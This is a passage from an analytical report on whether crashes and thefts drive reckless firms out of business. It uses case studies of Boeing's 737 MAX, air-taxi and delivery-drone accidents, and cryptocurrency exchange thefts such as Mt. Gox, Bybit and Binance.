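Insurers have more power over small airlines than these figures show. Mitchell and Maloney calculated that a crash for which the airline was at fault raised its insurance costs by about $10 million in total, or between a third and a half of the fall in its value. A large airline can pay that, but a small one might not be able to, and the FAA doesn't let airlines fly uninsured. A Canadian official told a parliamentary committee that after several accidents "the insurance may drive the company out of business faster than we could", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The official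 named no airline, so the remark is better evidence that regulators believe insurance costs can close an airline than of how often this happens.

New airlines most closely resemble reckless start-ups in other industries. A study of 19 airlines that began jet services after deregulation in 1978 estimated a passenger's risk of death at about 1 in 870,000 flights until 1986, compared with roughly 1 in 12 million on established airlines. By 1991, as Rose noted, most of the 19 had gone out of business. Crashes can't explain most of these failures, because only three of the airlines had a fatal crash in those years, one each. Price wars and debt also drove out airlines with clean records. The failures didn't keep riskier airlines out of the market for long. According to Savage, the new airlines of the early 1990s, including ValuJet, again had worse safety records than established ones.

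### Boeing and the 737 MAX

An airline can lose its passengers to a competitor in a day, but a maker of large passenger jets is much better protected from losing customers, as the 737 MAX showed.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 because Airbus was winning orders with a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing fitted larger engines to the 737, a design from the 1960s. The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing badly wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators, and congressional investigators found that it had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per plane if such training proved necessary. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the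 FAA about MCAS. The evidence of recklessness is strong, and much of it comes from decisions Boeing made years before anyone died.

The first MAX crash, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. An FAA analysis that December estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and Boeing's shares reached a record high in early March 2019. On 10 March a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March, after most other regulators. Boeing's shares fell by about 11% in the first two trading days after the crash, wiping out more than $25 billion in market value. The percentage loss was several times the average in the older studies of airlines and manufacturers,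 but investors were also reacting to the groundings, as they had with the DC-10.

American airlines could not fly the MAX with passengers for 20 months. Boeing dismissed its chief executive in December 2019, and by the next month it expected the crisis to cost it more than $18 billion. In 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Only $244 million of that was a fine. Airlines received $1.77 billion for the planes they could not use, and the victims' families received $500 million and could also sue separately. Boeing lost more than $35 billion between 2019 and 2024, though the pandemic, a strike and trouble with other aircraft caused a good deal of that.

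Few companies could survive losses like Boeing's. Boeing could borrow heavily, partly because lenders could see that its customers were not leaving. Its share of deliveries fell sharply during the 737 MAX grounding and has since mostly recovered.

| Year | Boeing deliveries | Airbus deliveries | Boeing's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 | 50% |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 | 31% |
| 2020 | 157 | 566 | 22% |
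| 2023 | 528 | 735 | 42% |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 | 31% |
| 2025 | 600 | 793 | 43% |

Boeing's orders also recovered. Customers cancelled more than 600 orders for the MAX in 2020, when the pandemic had left many airlines with planes they didn't need and long delivery delays gave them a contractual right to withdraw. In 2025, Boeing won more net orders than Airbus for the first time since 2018, about 1,170 to 890. It entered 2026 with more than 6,100 aircraft still to deliver, or ten years' work at its 2025 pace.

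The queue for new planes explains much of this. At the end of 2018, Airbus had about 7,600 unfilled orders and was delivering 800 aircraft a year, so it already had more than nine years of work. An airline that cancelled its MAX order in 2019 would have given up its place in Boeing's queue to join the end of Airbus's, which was at least as long. In the meantime, it would have had to keep old planes flying or lease others at high prices. It would also have needed to retrain its pilots and mechanics and buy new spare parts. Airbus couldn't easily build more planes because its engine makers and other suppliers were already struggling to keep up.

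Airlines also had a reason to want Boeing to survive. Without it, Airbus would have had almost no competition for large jets and could have charged what it liked. In June 2019, with the MAX still grounded, the owner of British Airways announced that it intended to buy 200 MAX jets. China's state-owned manufacturer, COMAC, has since put a competing jet into service, but in small numbers and mainly for Chinese airlines, so most airlines still depend on Boeing and Airbus.

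This protection has limits. Airbus has taken a clear lead in single-aisle jets, the part of the market that includes the MAX, so the crashes did lose Boeing some future sales. Boeing might have lost market share anyway, because it had no strong competitor to the largest version of the A320. A long order queue also delays the effect of lost sales, since an order Boeing fails to win this year may not reduce its deliveries for most of a decade.

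The losses did not make Boeing careful enough either. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an almost new MAX flown by Alaska Airlines, because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts. Nobody died. The FAA responded by barring Boeing from building more than 38 MAX jets a month, and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 after inspecting the company's production. The cap tied Boeing's growth directly to its safety. Airlines had been in no position to do this, and had spent five years complaining about Boeing's quality while waiting for its planes.

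## Air-taxi and drone companies after crashes

None of the air-taxi and drone crashes described here closed the company responsible, although makers of air taxis and delivery drones look much more fragile than Boeing. Many of them have little revenue and depend on investors or a parent company, whereas Boeing survived two fatal crashes partly because its customers could not switch to another manufacturer. The best-known companies to fail, Lilium and Volocopter, ran out of money without having badly hurt anyone. But most of the crashes were far milder than those of airlines and robotaxis. Several destroyed a prototype with nobody on board, and only one, at a light show in Orlando, is known to have seriously injured a member of the public.

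### Joby and Vertical Aerospace

Air taxis are small electric aircraft that take off and land vertically, and their makers hope to use them to carry a few passengers at a time across a city or to an airport. On 16 February 2022, a prototype built by the Californian start-up Joby Aviation crashed in a rural part of the state. The pilot was flying it from the ground, and nobody was hurt. Joby was deliberately testing the aircraft beyond the speeds and heights it expected in normal service. The aircraft had reached 181 knots (208 mph) in a dive, at about 8,900 feet, when a propeller blade bent and broke near its root, according to the NTSB text in accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summary DCA22FA082*. AIN's *NTSB Confirms Propeller Failure Caused Crash of Joby's eVTOL Prototype* (2024) explained that the broken blade set off a chain of failures in which the aircraft lost several more motors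 and propellers and then stopped responding to the pilot.

This was ordinary testing. Engineers chose harsher conditions than passengers should ever meet to find out what would break, and they tested where a falling aircraft was unlikely to hit anyone. Joby changed the design and its test methods, and it was flying another prototype later that year. Daleo reported that this prototype had covered nearly 25,000 miles by early 2024.

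Investors also kept backing Joby. Delta Air Lines invested $60 million eight months after the crash, and in October 2024 Toyota agreed to invest another $500 million. At the time of the crash, Joby planned to have its aircraft certified in 2023 and to start service in 2024, according to AVweb's *How Will The Joby Mishap Affect The Company’s Certification Timeline?*. It had done neither by the end of 2025. The crash may have caused some of the delay, but Joby's main Western competitors, including those that had not crashed, also missed their target dates.

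Vertical Aerospace, a British company, lost its prototype at Cotswold Airport on 9 August 2023, again with a remote pilot and nobody on board. The pilot had shut down one motor, as the test plan required, and the aircraft was 30 feet up when a blade came off another motor's propeller. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found that a glue joint between the blade's outer sheath and inner spar had failed. It also found that the unbalanced propeller then shook its mounting apart, which damaged the wiring and cut the thrust from two more motors. The control system kept the aircraft level, but it fell too fast to land safely.

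Vertical sent investigators its own report within 14 days, according to a company statement carried by 50SKYSHADES (2023). The report listed 36 improvements to Vertical's products and procedures, and the AAIB later agreed with its account of the cause, as Revolution.aero's *Manufacturing defect caused blade release in Vertical prototype crash, says AAIB* noted. AIN (2023) quoted Vertical saying that it had already redesigned the propeller before the accident, so it was flying with a part it had decided to replace. That would have been reckless if Vertical had known the glue was weak and had carried passengers. But the aircraft was empty and hovering over an airfield, so the worst likely outcome was losing it.

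Vertical planned to fly its second prototype in early 2024 but did not begin until July, 11 months after the crash. Later that year it nearly ran out of money, and its main lender rescued it in return for most of its shares. In December 2025 Vertical unveiled the model it intends to sell, which it hoped to have certified in 2028.

### Lilium and Volocopter

Lilium, based near Munich, also lost a prototype, which a fire destroyed on the ground during maintenance in February 2020. Nobody was injured. The company still raised more than half a billion dollars from investors when it joined the American stock market the following year. It ran short of cash in 2024, before it had flown a full-size aircraft with anyone on board. That October the German parliament's budget committee refused to guarantee a €50 million loan, and Lilium filed for insolvency soon afterwards. A group of investors agreed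 to rescue it that Christmas, but the money never arrived and it filed again in February 2025. Archer Aviation, an American competitor, bought its patents later that year for €18 million.

Volocopter, another German company, had hoped to carry paying passengers at the Paris Olympics in the summer of 2024, but it could not get its aircraft certified in time and flew only demonstrations. It filed for insolvency that December. In March 2025 Diamond, a Chinese-owned Austrian aircraft maker, bought the business and kept the name. This report counts a sale as an exit, so both German companies left the market, although work on Volocopter's aircraft may continue under Diamond.

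Lilium and Volocopter failed because certifying a new kind of aircraft takes years and is very expensive, and their backers stopped funding them before they had anything to sell. Vertical nearly failed for the same reason. Any rival that won the business they had hoped for did so because it had more cash, and nobody has shown that it was also safer.

The claim that markets remove reckless firms is still untested for air taxis, because none of these four companies has had a fatal crash with passengers on board. Joby and Vertical survived their crashes, but that is not evidence against the claim. Neither firm was clearly reckless, and neither crash was a serious accident in the sense used here, since nobody was hurt and only the companies lost anything.

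### Why a test crash costs so little

A company whose aircraft crashes in a remote place loses the aircraft and some months of work. It has no victims to compensate, faces no lawsuits from families, and usually has no service for a regulator to suspend. Investors expect some failures at this stage. Vertical's founder, Stephen Fitzpatrick, called the fault disappointing but "not wholly unexpected", a fair description that was also good public relations.

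Engineers also learn a lot from such a crash. They know exactly what the aircraft was supposed to do, they have recordings from its sensors, and they can still change the design before building hundreds of copies. Competitors can learn too if an independent investigator publishes the findings. The trade magazine Vertical (2024), which is independent of Joby, recommended the NTSB's report on Joby to other developers for this reason, though those developers had waited two years for it.

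Uber's crash in Tempe was the opposite case. The car's software discarded an object's history each time it reclassified the object, and engineers discovered this only after the car had killed someone. They could have discovered it on a closed track by pushing a dummy and a bicycle across the car's path.

But a test site can reveal only the dangers that engineers think to put there. Empty countryside has few cranes, garden trees or overhead cables, so a company that moves from testing to public service faces failures that its tests never produced. Amazon's drones are an example.

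### Amazon Prime Air

Five of Amazon's delivery drones crashed within four months in 2021 at its test site near Pendleton, Oregon. In June, a motor on one drone shut off as the drone switched from climbing to flying forwards. The drone fell about 160 feet and started a fire that burned roughly 25 acres. Former employees later told journalists that managers had put the schedule ahead of safety, which Amazon denied.

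Two more drones collided at Pendleton in September 2024, during tests of how they handled a motor failure. In December two MK30s, the newest model, crashed while Amazon was testing a software upgrade. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) attributed the crashes to lidar sensors that misread rain as the ground, which caused the drones to switch off their propellers more than 200 feet up. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* also reported that the altitude readings were wrong, but noted that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day.

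These test crashes were more worrying than Joby's because Amazon was already using the MK30 to deliver parcels in Arizona and Texas. According to press reports in 2025, Amazon had left out the switches that detected when its previous model was on the ground. Amazon denied that the switches would have prevented the crashes. Still, removing a simple backup from an aircraft that flies over houses can show recklessness whether or not it causes an accident.

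Amazon paused its drone deliveries in January 2025. It said the reason was concern about dust affecting the drones, not the December crashes. It resumed deliveries about two months later, after the FAA approved changes to the altitude sensors.

The next accident happened in public, in Tolleson, near Phoenix, on 1 October 2025. A construction crew put up a mobile crane between 7:30 and 8:00 that morning, and an Amazon drone hit it at 9:49. The crane operator stopped work and was assessing the strike when a second drone hit the crane, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. The NTSB (2025) put the second collision at about 9:58. One of the drones caught fire on the ground, but nobody was hurt.

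A temporary crane is hard to plan for because it does not appear on maps. The second collision is harder to excuse because, in the nine minutes after losing the first drone, Amazon either did not understand what had happened or did not stop another from flying the same way. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, told the FAA that the two crashes seemed to indicate a "systemic problem".

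Amazon restarted drone deliveries near Phoenix that Friday, two days after the collisions. It had finished an internal review, but the NTSB and FAA had only just announced their investigations, according to *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025). Amazon said it would inspect the landscape more carefully for obstacles such as cranes.

In November 2025 another MK30 struck a cable in Waco, Texas, and the NTSB decided not to investigate. In February 2026 one crashed into an apartment building in Richardson, a suburb of Dallas, FLYING reported. On 20 November 2026 a drone delivered a bottle of shampoo to a garden near Detroit, then clipped a fibre-optic cable as it climbed and lost a propeller. *Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* (Kimmins, 2026) quotes the customer, Jim Brennan, who recalled thinking beforehand, "It's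 going to come up under that wire." The drone came down on a garage roof in Huntington Woods, and nobody on the ground was injured, according to *Drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop; federal regulators gathering information* (Carmody, 2026).

Amazon's drones were still hitting cables a year after the Waco accident. This is the best evidence that the company has been slow to learn. Together with the missing switches and the return to flying after two days in Arizona, it makes a reasonable case that Amazon takes too much risk, but it does not show that Amazon takes more risk than its rivals. In 2022 a drone from Wing, Alphabet's delivery company, came down on a power line in an Australian suburb and cut power to about 2,000 homes. Amazon has also been flying in more places, so more accidents do not necessarily mean that each flight has become more dangerous.

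Amazon wants to deliver 500 million packages a year by drone by 2030, according to TTNews' *FAA Probes Amazon Drone Crashes Near Phoenix*. Even if one delivery in a million ended in a crash, there would be 500 crashes a year. Amazon's MK30 drone weighs about 80 pounds, so some of those crashes would probably hurt people.

Amazon's customers have little reason to penalise the company after a crash, since anyone who distrusts its drones can have parcels delivered by van. The people most at risk are neighbours and passers-by, who may have ordered nothing. Regulators also seem to be moving towards allowing more drone flights. The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would greatly expand commercial drone flying. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) noted that delivery companies were growing in anticipation of the rule when the Michigan drone crashed.

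### Swiss Post and Matternet

Swiss Post, the state-owned postal service, used drones from the Californian company Matternet to fly laboratory samples between hospitals. In January 2019 one came down in Lake Zurich under its emergency parachute. Swiss Post stopped the flights and later resumed them. On 9 May another drone failed over Zurich. Its parachute cord broke, and it hit the ground at full speed about 50 yards from a group of young children.

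Swiss Post suspended the service again and asked outside experts to review it. Flights restarted in early 2020, roughly eight months after the second crash. In 2022 Swiss Post handed the business to Matternet, its supplier.

This is the closest case here to a customer leaving after an accident, but it only loosely fits that description. Swiss Post continued for more than two years after flights resumed, so the crashes are unlikely to have been the only reason it left. Its departure also did not drive Matternet out of the market. Matternet had another customer in the United States, the delivery company UPS, which had begun using its drones at a North Carolina hospital in March 2019. In 2022, the FAA certified the model as airworthy.

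The 2019 crashes look more like the failures of an immature product than recklessness, because Matternet had fitted its drones with parachutes and the parachute worked in the first crash. But the company discovered the weakness in the parachute cord over a city, with children nearby, when it could have discovered it by dropping drones in an empty field.

### The light show in Orlando

Sky Elements, a Texas company, flies hundreds of lit drones in formation to make pictures in the night sky. It was due to fly 500 of them over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones were not accepting their launch data, and the crew did not have the whole fleet on the network until about five minutes before showtime. The crew then restarted all the drones, removed two that still had faults, and launched the rest.

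The crew had never sent the file containing the final flight paths. The drones rose unevenly, shifted position as they moved into their first picture, and began to collide. Two other mistakes had increased the danger to the audience. Someone had rotated the show by 7 degrees, which moved the electronic boundary towards the crowd, and had set that boundary to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre. One drone, weighing little more than two pounds, flew at the spectators and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed heart surgery, and his mother said the drone had damaged one of his heart valves (DroneDJ, 2024).

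Within a week the FAA suspended the waiver that let a single Sky Elements pilot fly many drones at once, at night and near people. The company could not legally perform without it, according to Fox News. Sky Elements pulled out of a New Year's Eve show in Dallas, and Universal Orlando removed the drones from its evening show. Because the suspension kept the company from performing, it is impossible to tell how many other customers would have cancelled by choice.

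FOX 35's *FAA announces suspension restricting drone company after holiday show mishap* reported that the FAA's suspension would last while the NTSB investigated, which the NTSB said could take up to two years. But Sky Elements had permission to fly again at Universal from 11 April 2025, according to KennythePirate's *Will Drones Return to Universal Orlando's Nighttime Show* (2025). That was about 15 weeks after the suspension, almost exactly as long as the FAA had grounded ValuJet. The first waiver covered only the theme park, but a reference in the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for a July show in New Mexico shows that a more general one was in force by early June.

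Sky Elements returned to a full schedule of shows. On the Fourth of July weekend it attempted 26 shows in 24 hours and completed 25, a world record, according to DroneXL (2025). It scheduled 90 shows across the country for the same holiday in 2026. In September 2026, the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) let it fly up to 1,800 feet over New York Harbor, where the usual limit is 400 feet. The boy's mother sued the city and several companies in August 2025, and the case was still open 11 months later, according to DroneXL's *Sky Elements Marks America's 250th With 700 Drones in Irving* (2026).

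Sky Elements has since changed how it runs its shows. Two licensed pilots now attend each one and separately confirm that the crew has finished its checks, a step that would probably have caught the missing file. The crew also has more time to prepare, and new software cuts the motors of any drone that strays. These changes are sensible but fairly obvious, and a company flying 500 drones beside a crowd could have made them before it injured a child.

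It is harder to tell whether Sky Elements was reckless. In a statement quoted in FOX 35's *Universal Orlando drones*, the company blamed "actions outside the scope of our established operating procedures". That is true of the boundary setting, but a procedure that lets a crew launch without the flight paths is weak. The NTSB's preliminary report did not compare the company with other operators. On this evidence, the Orlando accident was a case of carelessness under time pressure, and it may have been typical of a young industry.

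Operators may also have competed on safety after the accident. In January 2026 a new trade body, the Drone Light Show Alliance, published safety standards for the industry. In its press release, Preston Ward, the chief pilot and general counsel of Sky Elements, complained that other companies had "begun treating safety as a trade secret". If they were using safety to win business, the market was working partly as its defenders expect, and Sky Elements had an interest in stopping them. But Ward's complaint also had merit, because a company that gains customers by being safer has a reason to keep its methods secret, and accidents it knows how to prevent will then continue at other companies.

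### Who can afford to wait

| Company | Accident | Interruption | Who stopped the flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joby | Lost a prototype, February 2022 | Less than a year | The company |
| Vertical Aerospace | Lost a prototype, August 2023 | About 11 months | The company, which had to finish a new aircraft |
| Matternet and Swiss Post | Second crash, May 2019 | About eight months | Swiss Post |
| Amazon | Test crashes, December 2024 | About two months | Amazon |
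| Amazon | Hit a crane twice, October 2025 | Two days | Amazon |
| Sky Elements | Injured a child, December 2024 | About 15 weeks | The FAA |

A suspension closes a company only if the company runs out of money before it ends. Suppose a drone maker spends $5 million a month on staff and premises and has $15 million in the bank. It could survive a two-month suspension, but a four-month one would bankrupt it unless someone lent it more. A unit of Amazon with the same costs could wait for years, because Amazon has annual sales of more than $600 billion and can easily cover $60 million a year.

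Rich owners gave some self-driving companies the same protection. This can help safety, because a firm that has the money to wait has less reason to resume operations before it has fixed the fault. Amazon spent about two months on its altitude sensors in early 2025 and could easily have spent six. But the money protects a firm equally well if it learns nothing, and after the crane collisions Amazon resumed flights sooner than it financially had to.

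Sky Elements had no parent on that scale, and it survived because the suspension cost it little and demand was high. Its drones are small and reusable. Its chief executive, Rick Boss, estimated that about 1,500 American drone shows were planned for 2026, up from fewer than 30 a year five years earlier, and operators had waiting lists. The timing also helped, because the FAA suspended the company just after Christmas and let it resume flying in April. It missed New Year's Eve but not the Fourth of July, and the rest of the suspension fell in a quiet part of the year for outdoor events.

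## Cryptocurrency exchanges after thefts

Air-taxi and drone companies have had too few serious accidents to show how often such accidents put the responsible firm out of business. Cryptocurrency exchanges, the companies through which most people buy and sell Bitcoin and similar assets, have suffered dozens of thefts, and researchers have counted which exchanges closed afterwards. These counts are some of the best evidence for the claim that markets remove reckless firms, because an exchange is much more likely to close in the months around a theft than at other times. But most of the robbed exchanges stayed open past the quarter of the theft, and the two that suffered the largest thefts on record survived them.

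### What an exchange holds

To spend a bitcoin, a person needs its private key, a long secret number. Most exchanges keep these keys for their customers. Customers see a balance, as they would at a bank, but in effect they have the exchange's promise to hand over the coins on request. Nobody can reverse a Bitcoin payment, so a thief who copies the keys can move the coins beyond the exchange's reach within minutes. Unlike bank deposits, these accounts generally have no government insurance.

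Suppose an exchange owes its customers $100 million in coins, holds all of them, and has another $5 million of its own. If a thief takes $4 million, the exchange can replace the coins and carry on. If the thief takes $20 million, the exchange has $85 million left to meet $100 million of claims. Customers who withdraw early get all their money and the last ones get nothing, so everyone has a reason to hurry. These withdrawals can close the exchange in a day, even if it might have repaid the shortfall over several years.

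Customers should be more effective at disciplining exchanges than airlines or robotaxi companies. They lose their own money in a theft, can move whatever remains almost instantly, and can choose among dozens of competitors that offer much the same service.

### Eighty Bitcoin exchanges

In *Revisiting the Risks of Bitcoin Currency Exchange Closure*, Moore, Christin and Szurdi (2016) followed 80 exchanges that opened between 2010 and early 2015. They defined a breach as any event in which customers lost money through the operators' negligence or misconduct, including hacking, accidental loss of data, theft by the operators and confiscation by the authorities. The Polish exchange Bitomat, for example, reportedly lost all 17,000 of its customers' bitcoins by restarting a server incorrectly.

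Of the 80 exchanges, 38 closed. Breaches hit 25, and 15 of those closed.

| | Closed | Stayed open | Share that closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges with a breach | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| Exchanges with no known breach | 23 | 32 | 42% |

The paper's full list marks 26 exchanges as breached, which would change the percentages to 58% and 43%. The gap is modest either way. If breaches made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one in the table would still occur by chance about 13% of the time.

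The link looks far stronger when Moore and colleagues divide the same data into three-month periods, which gives 547 observations, each covering one exchange in one period.

| | Closed that quarter | Stayed open | Share that closed | Odds of closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters with a breach | 10 | 17 | 37% | 10 ÷ 17 = 0.59 |
| Quarters without a breach | 28 | 492 | 5% | 28 ÷ 492 = 0.057 |

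The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it did not. Dividing one set of odds by another gives an odds ratio, here 0.59 ÷ 0.057, or about 10. Moore and colleagues put the ratio at about 13 after adjusting for each exchange's trading volume and for changes over time. The probability of closing rose from 5% to 37% with a breach, or about sevenfold, so the odds ratio does not mean that a breach made closing 13 times as likely.

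Comparing exchanges over their whole lifetimes hides most of this effect for two reasons. Bitcoin exchanges often failed even without a breach, so over several years those that were never breached closed almost as often as those that were. And, as with the injury claims in Oregon, firms that last longer have more time to suffer a breach, which makes breaches look less harmful than they are. Moore and Christin found no link between breaches and closure in an earlier study that treated each exchange's whole life as a single observation.

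Larger exchanges were less likely to close. Each doubling of daily trading volume was associated with 12% lower odds of closing, so an exchange with a thousand times the volume of another would have had about 72% lower odds. A lack of competition seems to have protected exchanges even more than size did. Exchanges had 91% lower odds of closing if they did at least 90% of their business in national currencies handled by no more than one competitor. Moore and colleagues suggest that these exchanges faced less pressure on their profit margins. Their customers, like Boeing's, also had fewer alternatives.

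There is little evidence that exchanges became more careful after breaches. One measure is whether they added two-factor login, which asks customers for a second code as well as a password. In 15 of the 20 cases where dates could be compared, the exchange already offered it when the breach happened. In four, the archived web pages did not go back far enough to tell. Only one exchange, Bitfloor, demonstrably added it afterwards. This is a narrow test, because two-factor login protects customers' accounts but not the exchange's own keys. Bitfloor lost about 24,000 bitcoins when thieves got into backup copies of its keys. Other exchanges may have improved how they stored keys without telling anyone.

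Two-factor login was one of the few safeguards customers could see, but it did not clearly help exchanges survive. Of the exchanges still open in 2015, 93% offered it, compared with 56% of the closed ones for which the researchers had information. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for trading volume and time.

### A larger study

Mukherjee and Moore, in *Cryptocurrency Exchange Closure Revisited (Again)*, examined 822 exchanges that operated between 2010 and 2022, of which 327 (40%) closed. Exchanges that had suffered a breach had about 2.3 times the odds of closing compared with those that had not. The result was only weakly significant, with a margin of error from just under 1 to nearly 6, where 1 means no effect.

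The fall from 13 to 2.3 is smaller than it looks, because the larger study measured whether an exchange that had ever suffered a breach had closed by the end of the data, not whether it closed in the same quarter as the breach. The lifetime figures for the 80 Bitcoin exchanges measure nearly the same thing. The odds of closure were 15 ÷ 10 with a breach and 23 ÷ 32 without one, a ratio of 2.1. The two studies' results are therefore roughly consistent, but the larger study doesn't show whether closures still cluster around thefts.

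Mukherjee and Moore also used survival analysis, which measures how long exchanges last as well as whether they close. At each point in time, it compares the exchanges that close with all those still running, so it can include exchanges that were still open when the study ended. Exchanges with a breach closed at 1.06 times the rate of the others, which is practically no difference. But this estimate is also imprecise. The true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.6 and 2, so the study does not rule out that breaches doubled the rate of closure.

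The data were also more limited than the number of exchanges suggests. Mukherjee and Moore recorded breaches at only 32 of the 822 exchanges, or 4%, compared with about 31% in the earlier study. Security may have improved, but thefts at small, obscure exchanges probably went unrecorded, which would make the comparison less reliable. The researchers also had no reliable opening date for 270 exchanges.

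Other characteristics predicted closure better. Exchanges that dealt only in cryptocurrencies had roughly 60% higher odds of closing. Mukherjee and Moore point out that these exchanges can avoid regulators more easily, which may encourage them to take risks, and that their owners can more easily run off with the deposits. Exchanges that accepted American customers also closed sooner, perhaps because American regulators have penalized some platforms and shut others down.

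### Why exchanges closed around a breach

Even an odds ratio of 13 does not show that customers drove out careless exchanges, since some operators stole the coins themselves. Moore and colleagues counted these cases as breaches because outsiders often can't tell whether an exchange lost its coins through incompetence or malice. When an owner empties the accounts and shuts the website, the closure is part of the theft rather than a penalty for recklessness. If several of the ten closures in breach quarters were thefts by owners, the market explains much less of the result.

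Secrecy probably inflates the figure too. An exchange that can cover a theft out of its profits has a strong incentive to keep it secret, so the breaches that become public are disproportionately the ones too large to hide. Bitcoin-24.com suffered a breach in October 2012 that became public only the following March. Financial trouble could also precede a theft, as it may have preceded accidents at some airlines, if a failing exchange spends less on security or its owners start stealing from it.

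Still, some of the effect must be real, since an exchange that cannot return its customers' coins can hardly stay open. But most of the penalty is the theft itself, which comes before customers or regulators respond. Its size depends on how much the thief took and how much money the exchange had in reserve. As with robotaxi companies, having more money may protect an exchange better than being careful.

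Exchanges that closed often did not repay their customers in full. Moore and colleagues found evidence about repayment for 16 of the 38 exchanges that closed. Five had repaid their customers in full, five had repaid part of the money, and six had repaid nothing.

### Mt. Gox and Bybit

Mt. Gox, based in Tokyo, was the leading Bitcoin exchange until mid-2013. In February 2014 it stopped all withdrawals, filed for bankruptcy protection, and announced that about 850,000 bitcoins were missing, most of them belonging to customers. It later found about 200,000 in an old wallet. Some creditors received cash repayments in December 2023, and repayments in bitcoin began in July 2024.

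Mt. Gox's exit was about as complete as a market exit can be, but it came very late. The exchange had already suffered a public breach in June 2011 and stayed the market leader for two more years. According to American prosecutors, thieves began draining its coins in September 2011, so customers kept depositing money for more than two years while the theft went on. They didn't know about it, so they had no reason to leave, and by the time they found out, the exchange had already failed.

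Safer firms did not simply take over either. One competitor was BTC-e, which Moore and colleagues list among the breached exchanges that survived. American authorities shut it down in 2017. In 2023 prosecutors charged a Russian man, Alexey Bilyuchenko, with helping to steal Mt. Gox's bitcoins and helping to run BTC-e. If the charges are true, some customers looking for a more trustworthy exchange could have moved to one that a participant in the theft helped run.

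Bybit, by contrast, recovered quickly. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange in what was then the largest cryptocurrency theft. They had tampered with an outside supplier's software so that Bybit's staff approved a different transfer from the one on their screens. Customers rushed to withdraw about $4 billion, roughly a quarter of what the exchange held. Bybit kept withdrawals open and replaced the missing coins within about three days through loans, purchases and large deposits.

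Competitors provided some of the help. Bitget, another exchange, lent Bybit 40,000 ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, worth about $100 million at the time. Exchanges have reason to support a weakened rival rather than try to drive it out of business if they fear that its collapse would frighten customers away from all of them. Estimates of how much business Bybit lost differ, but it remained one of the largest exchanges.

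### Binance

Binance, the largest exchange, is a test of how customers respond to misconduct as well as theft. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to US charges that included failing to guard against money laundering, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty and stepped down as chief executive. The plea is good evidence that Binance broke rules to grow, though the rules concerned criminals' use of the exchange, not the security of customers' coins.

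Binance's customers reacted calmly. They withdrew about $800 million in the first day or so (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023, *Binance saw $800 million in outflows*), less than analysts had expected.

Binance did lose market share over the following years. Its share of Bitcoin spot trading, in which buyers get the coins immediately, had peaked at 77% after its competitor FTX collapsed in 2022. By February 2026 it was 27%, and its share of spot trading in all tokens had fallen from 52% to 32%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Binance’s Grip on Crypto Loosens as Market Crash Rattles Faith* (2026). The guilty plea does not explain most of this decline. The peak was partly the result of Binance charging no fees on many Bitcoin trades from mid-2022 until March 2023. More recently, a market crash had shaken traders' confidence.

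Binance then lost more customers because of European regulators. It needed a licence under new EU rules but withdrew its application in June 2026, after press reports that the application would fail. On 1 July it stopped taking deposits and orders from users in France, Italy, Poland and Spain. Allium's *Binance outflows shifted to self-custody into the MiCA deadline* (2026) measured $3.5 billion of net withdrawals from Binance between January and July 2026, which were fastest in the second half of June.

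The long decline had nevertheless paused before the theft. Binance's share of spot trading among the ten largest exchanges rose from 38.7% in the second quarter to 42.7% in the third, according to figures from the data company CoinGecko reported in EconoTimes' *Binance’s Q3 Spot Market Share Rose to 42.7%, CoinGecko Says* (2026).

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, roughly four times what Bybit had lost. The FBI blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor. The apparent cause was an employee's compromised laptop, according to Claims Journal's *Binance Details $3.6 Billion in Net Outflows After Cyber Theft* (2026). The theft alone does not establish that Binance was more careless than its rivals, although losing so much through one laptop suggests poor protection. Hackers had also drained hundreds of millions of dollars from Bitget only a month earlier.

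Binance froze withdrawals for more than two days, so customers could not leave while alarm was greatest. It promised to cover the whole loss and soon replaced about 95% of the stolen coins from its own treasury and its emergency and insurance funds. After it reopened on 1 November, customers withdrew a net $4.72 billion, about 3% of the assets on the platform, according to AsiaOne's *Binance clients pull $6b after hack as crypto world studies fallout* (2026). The total later reached $5.6 billion. By the early hours of 3 November, deposits exceeded withdrawals, according to Binance figures reported in Ishtiaque's *Binance Sees Deposits Overtake Withdrawals as It Covers 95% of Stolen Assets* (2026).

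After FTX collapsed in 2022, customers withdrew about $6 billion from Binance over a 72-hour period. They reacted at least as strongly to a competitor's failure as to the record theft from Binance itself.

| Exchange | Loss | Loss as a share of assets held | Net withdrawals as a share of assets held | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mt. Gox, 2014 | About 850,000 bitcoins | Most of its bitcoins | None, because it blocked them | Bankrupt |
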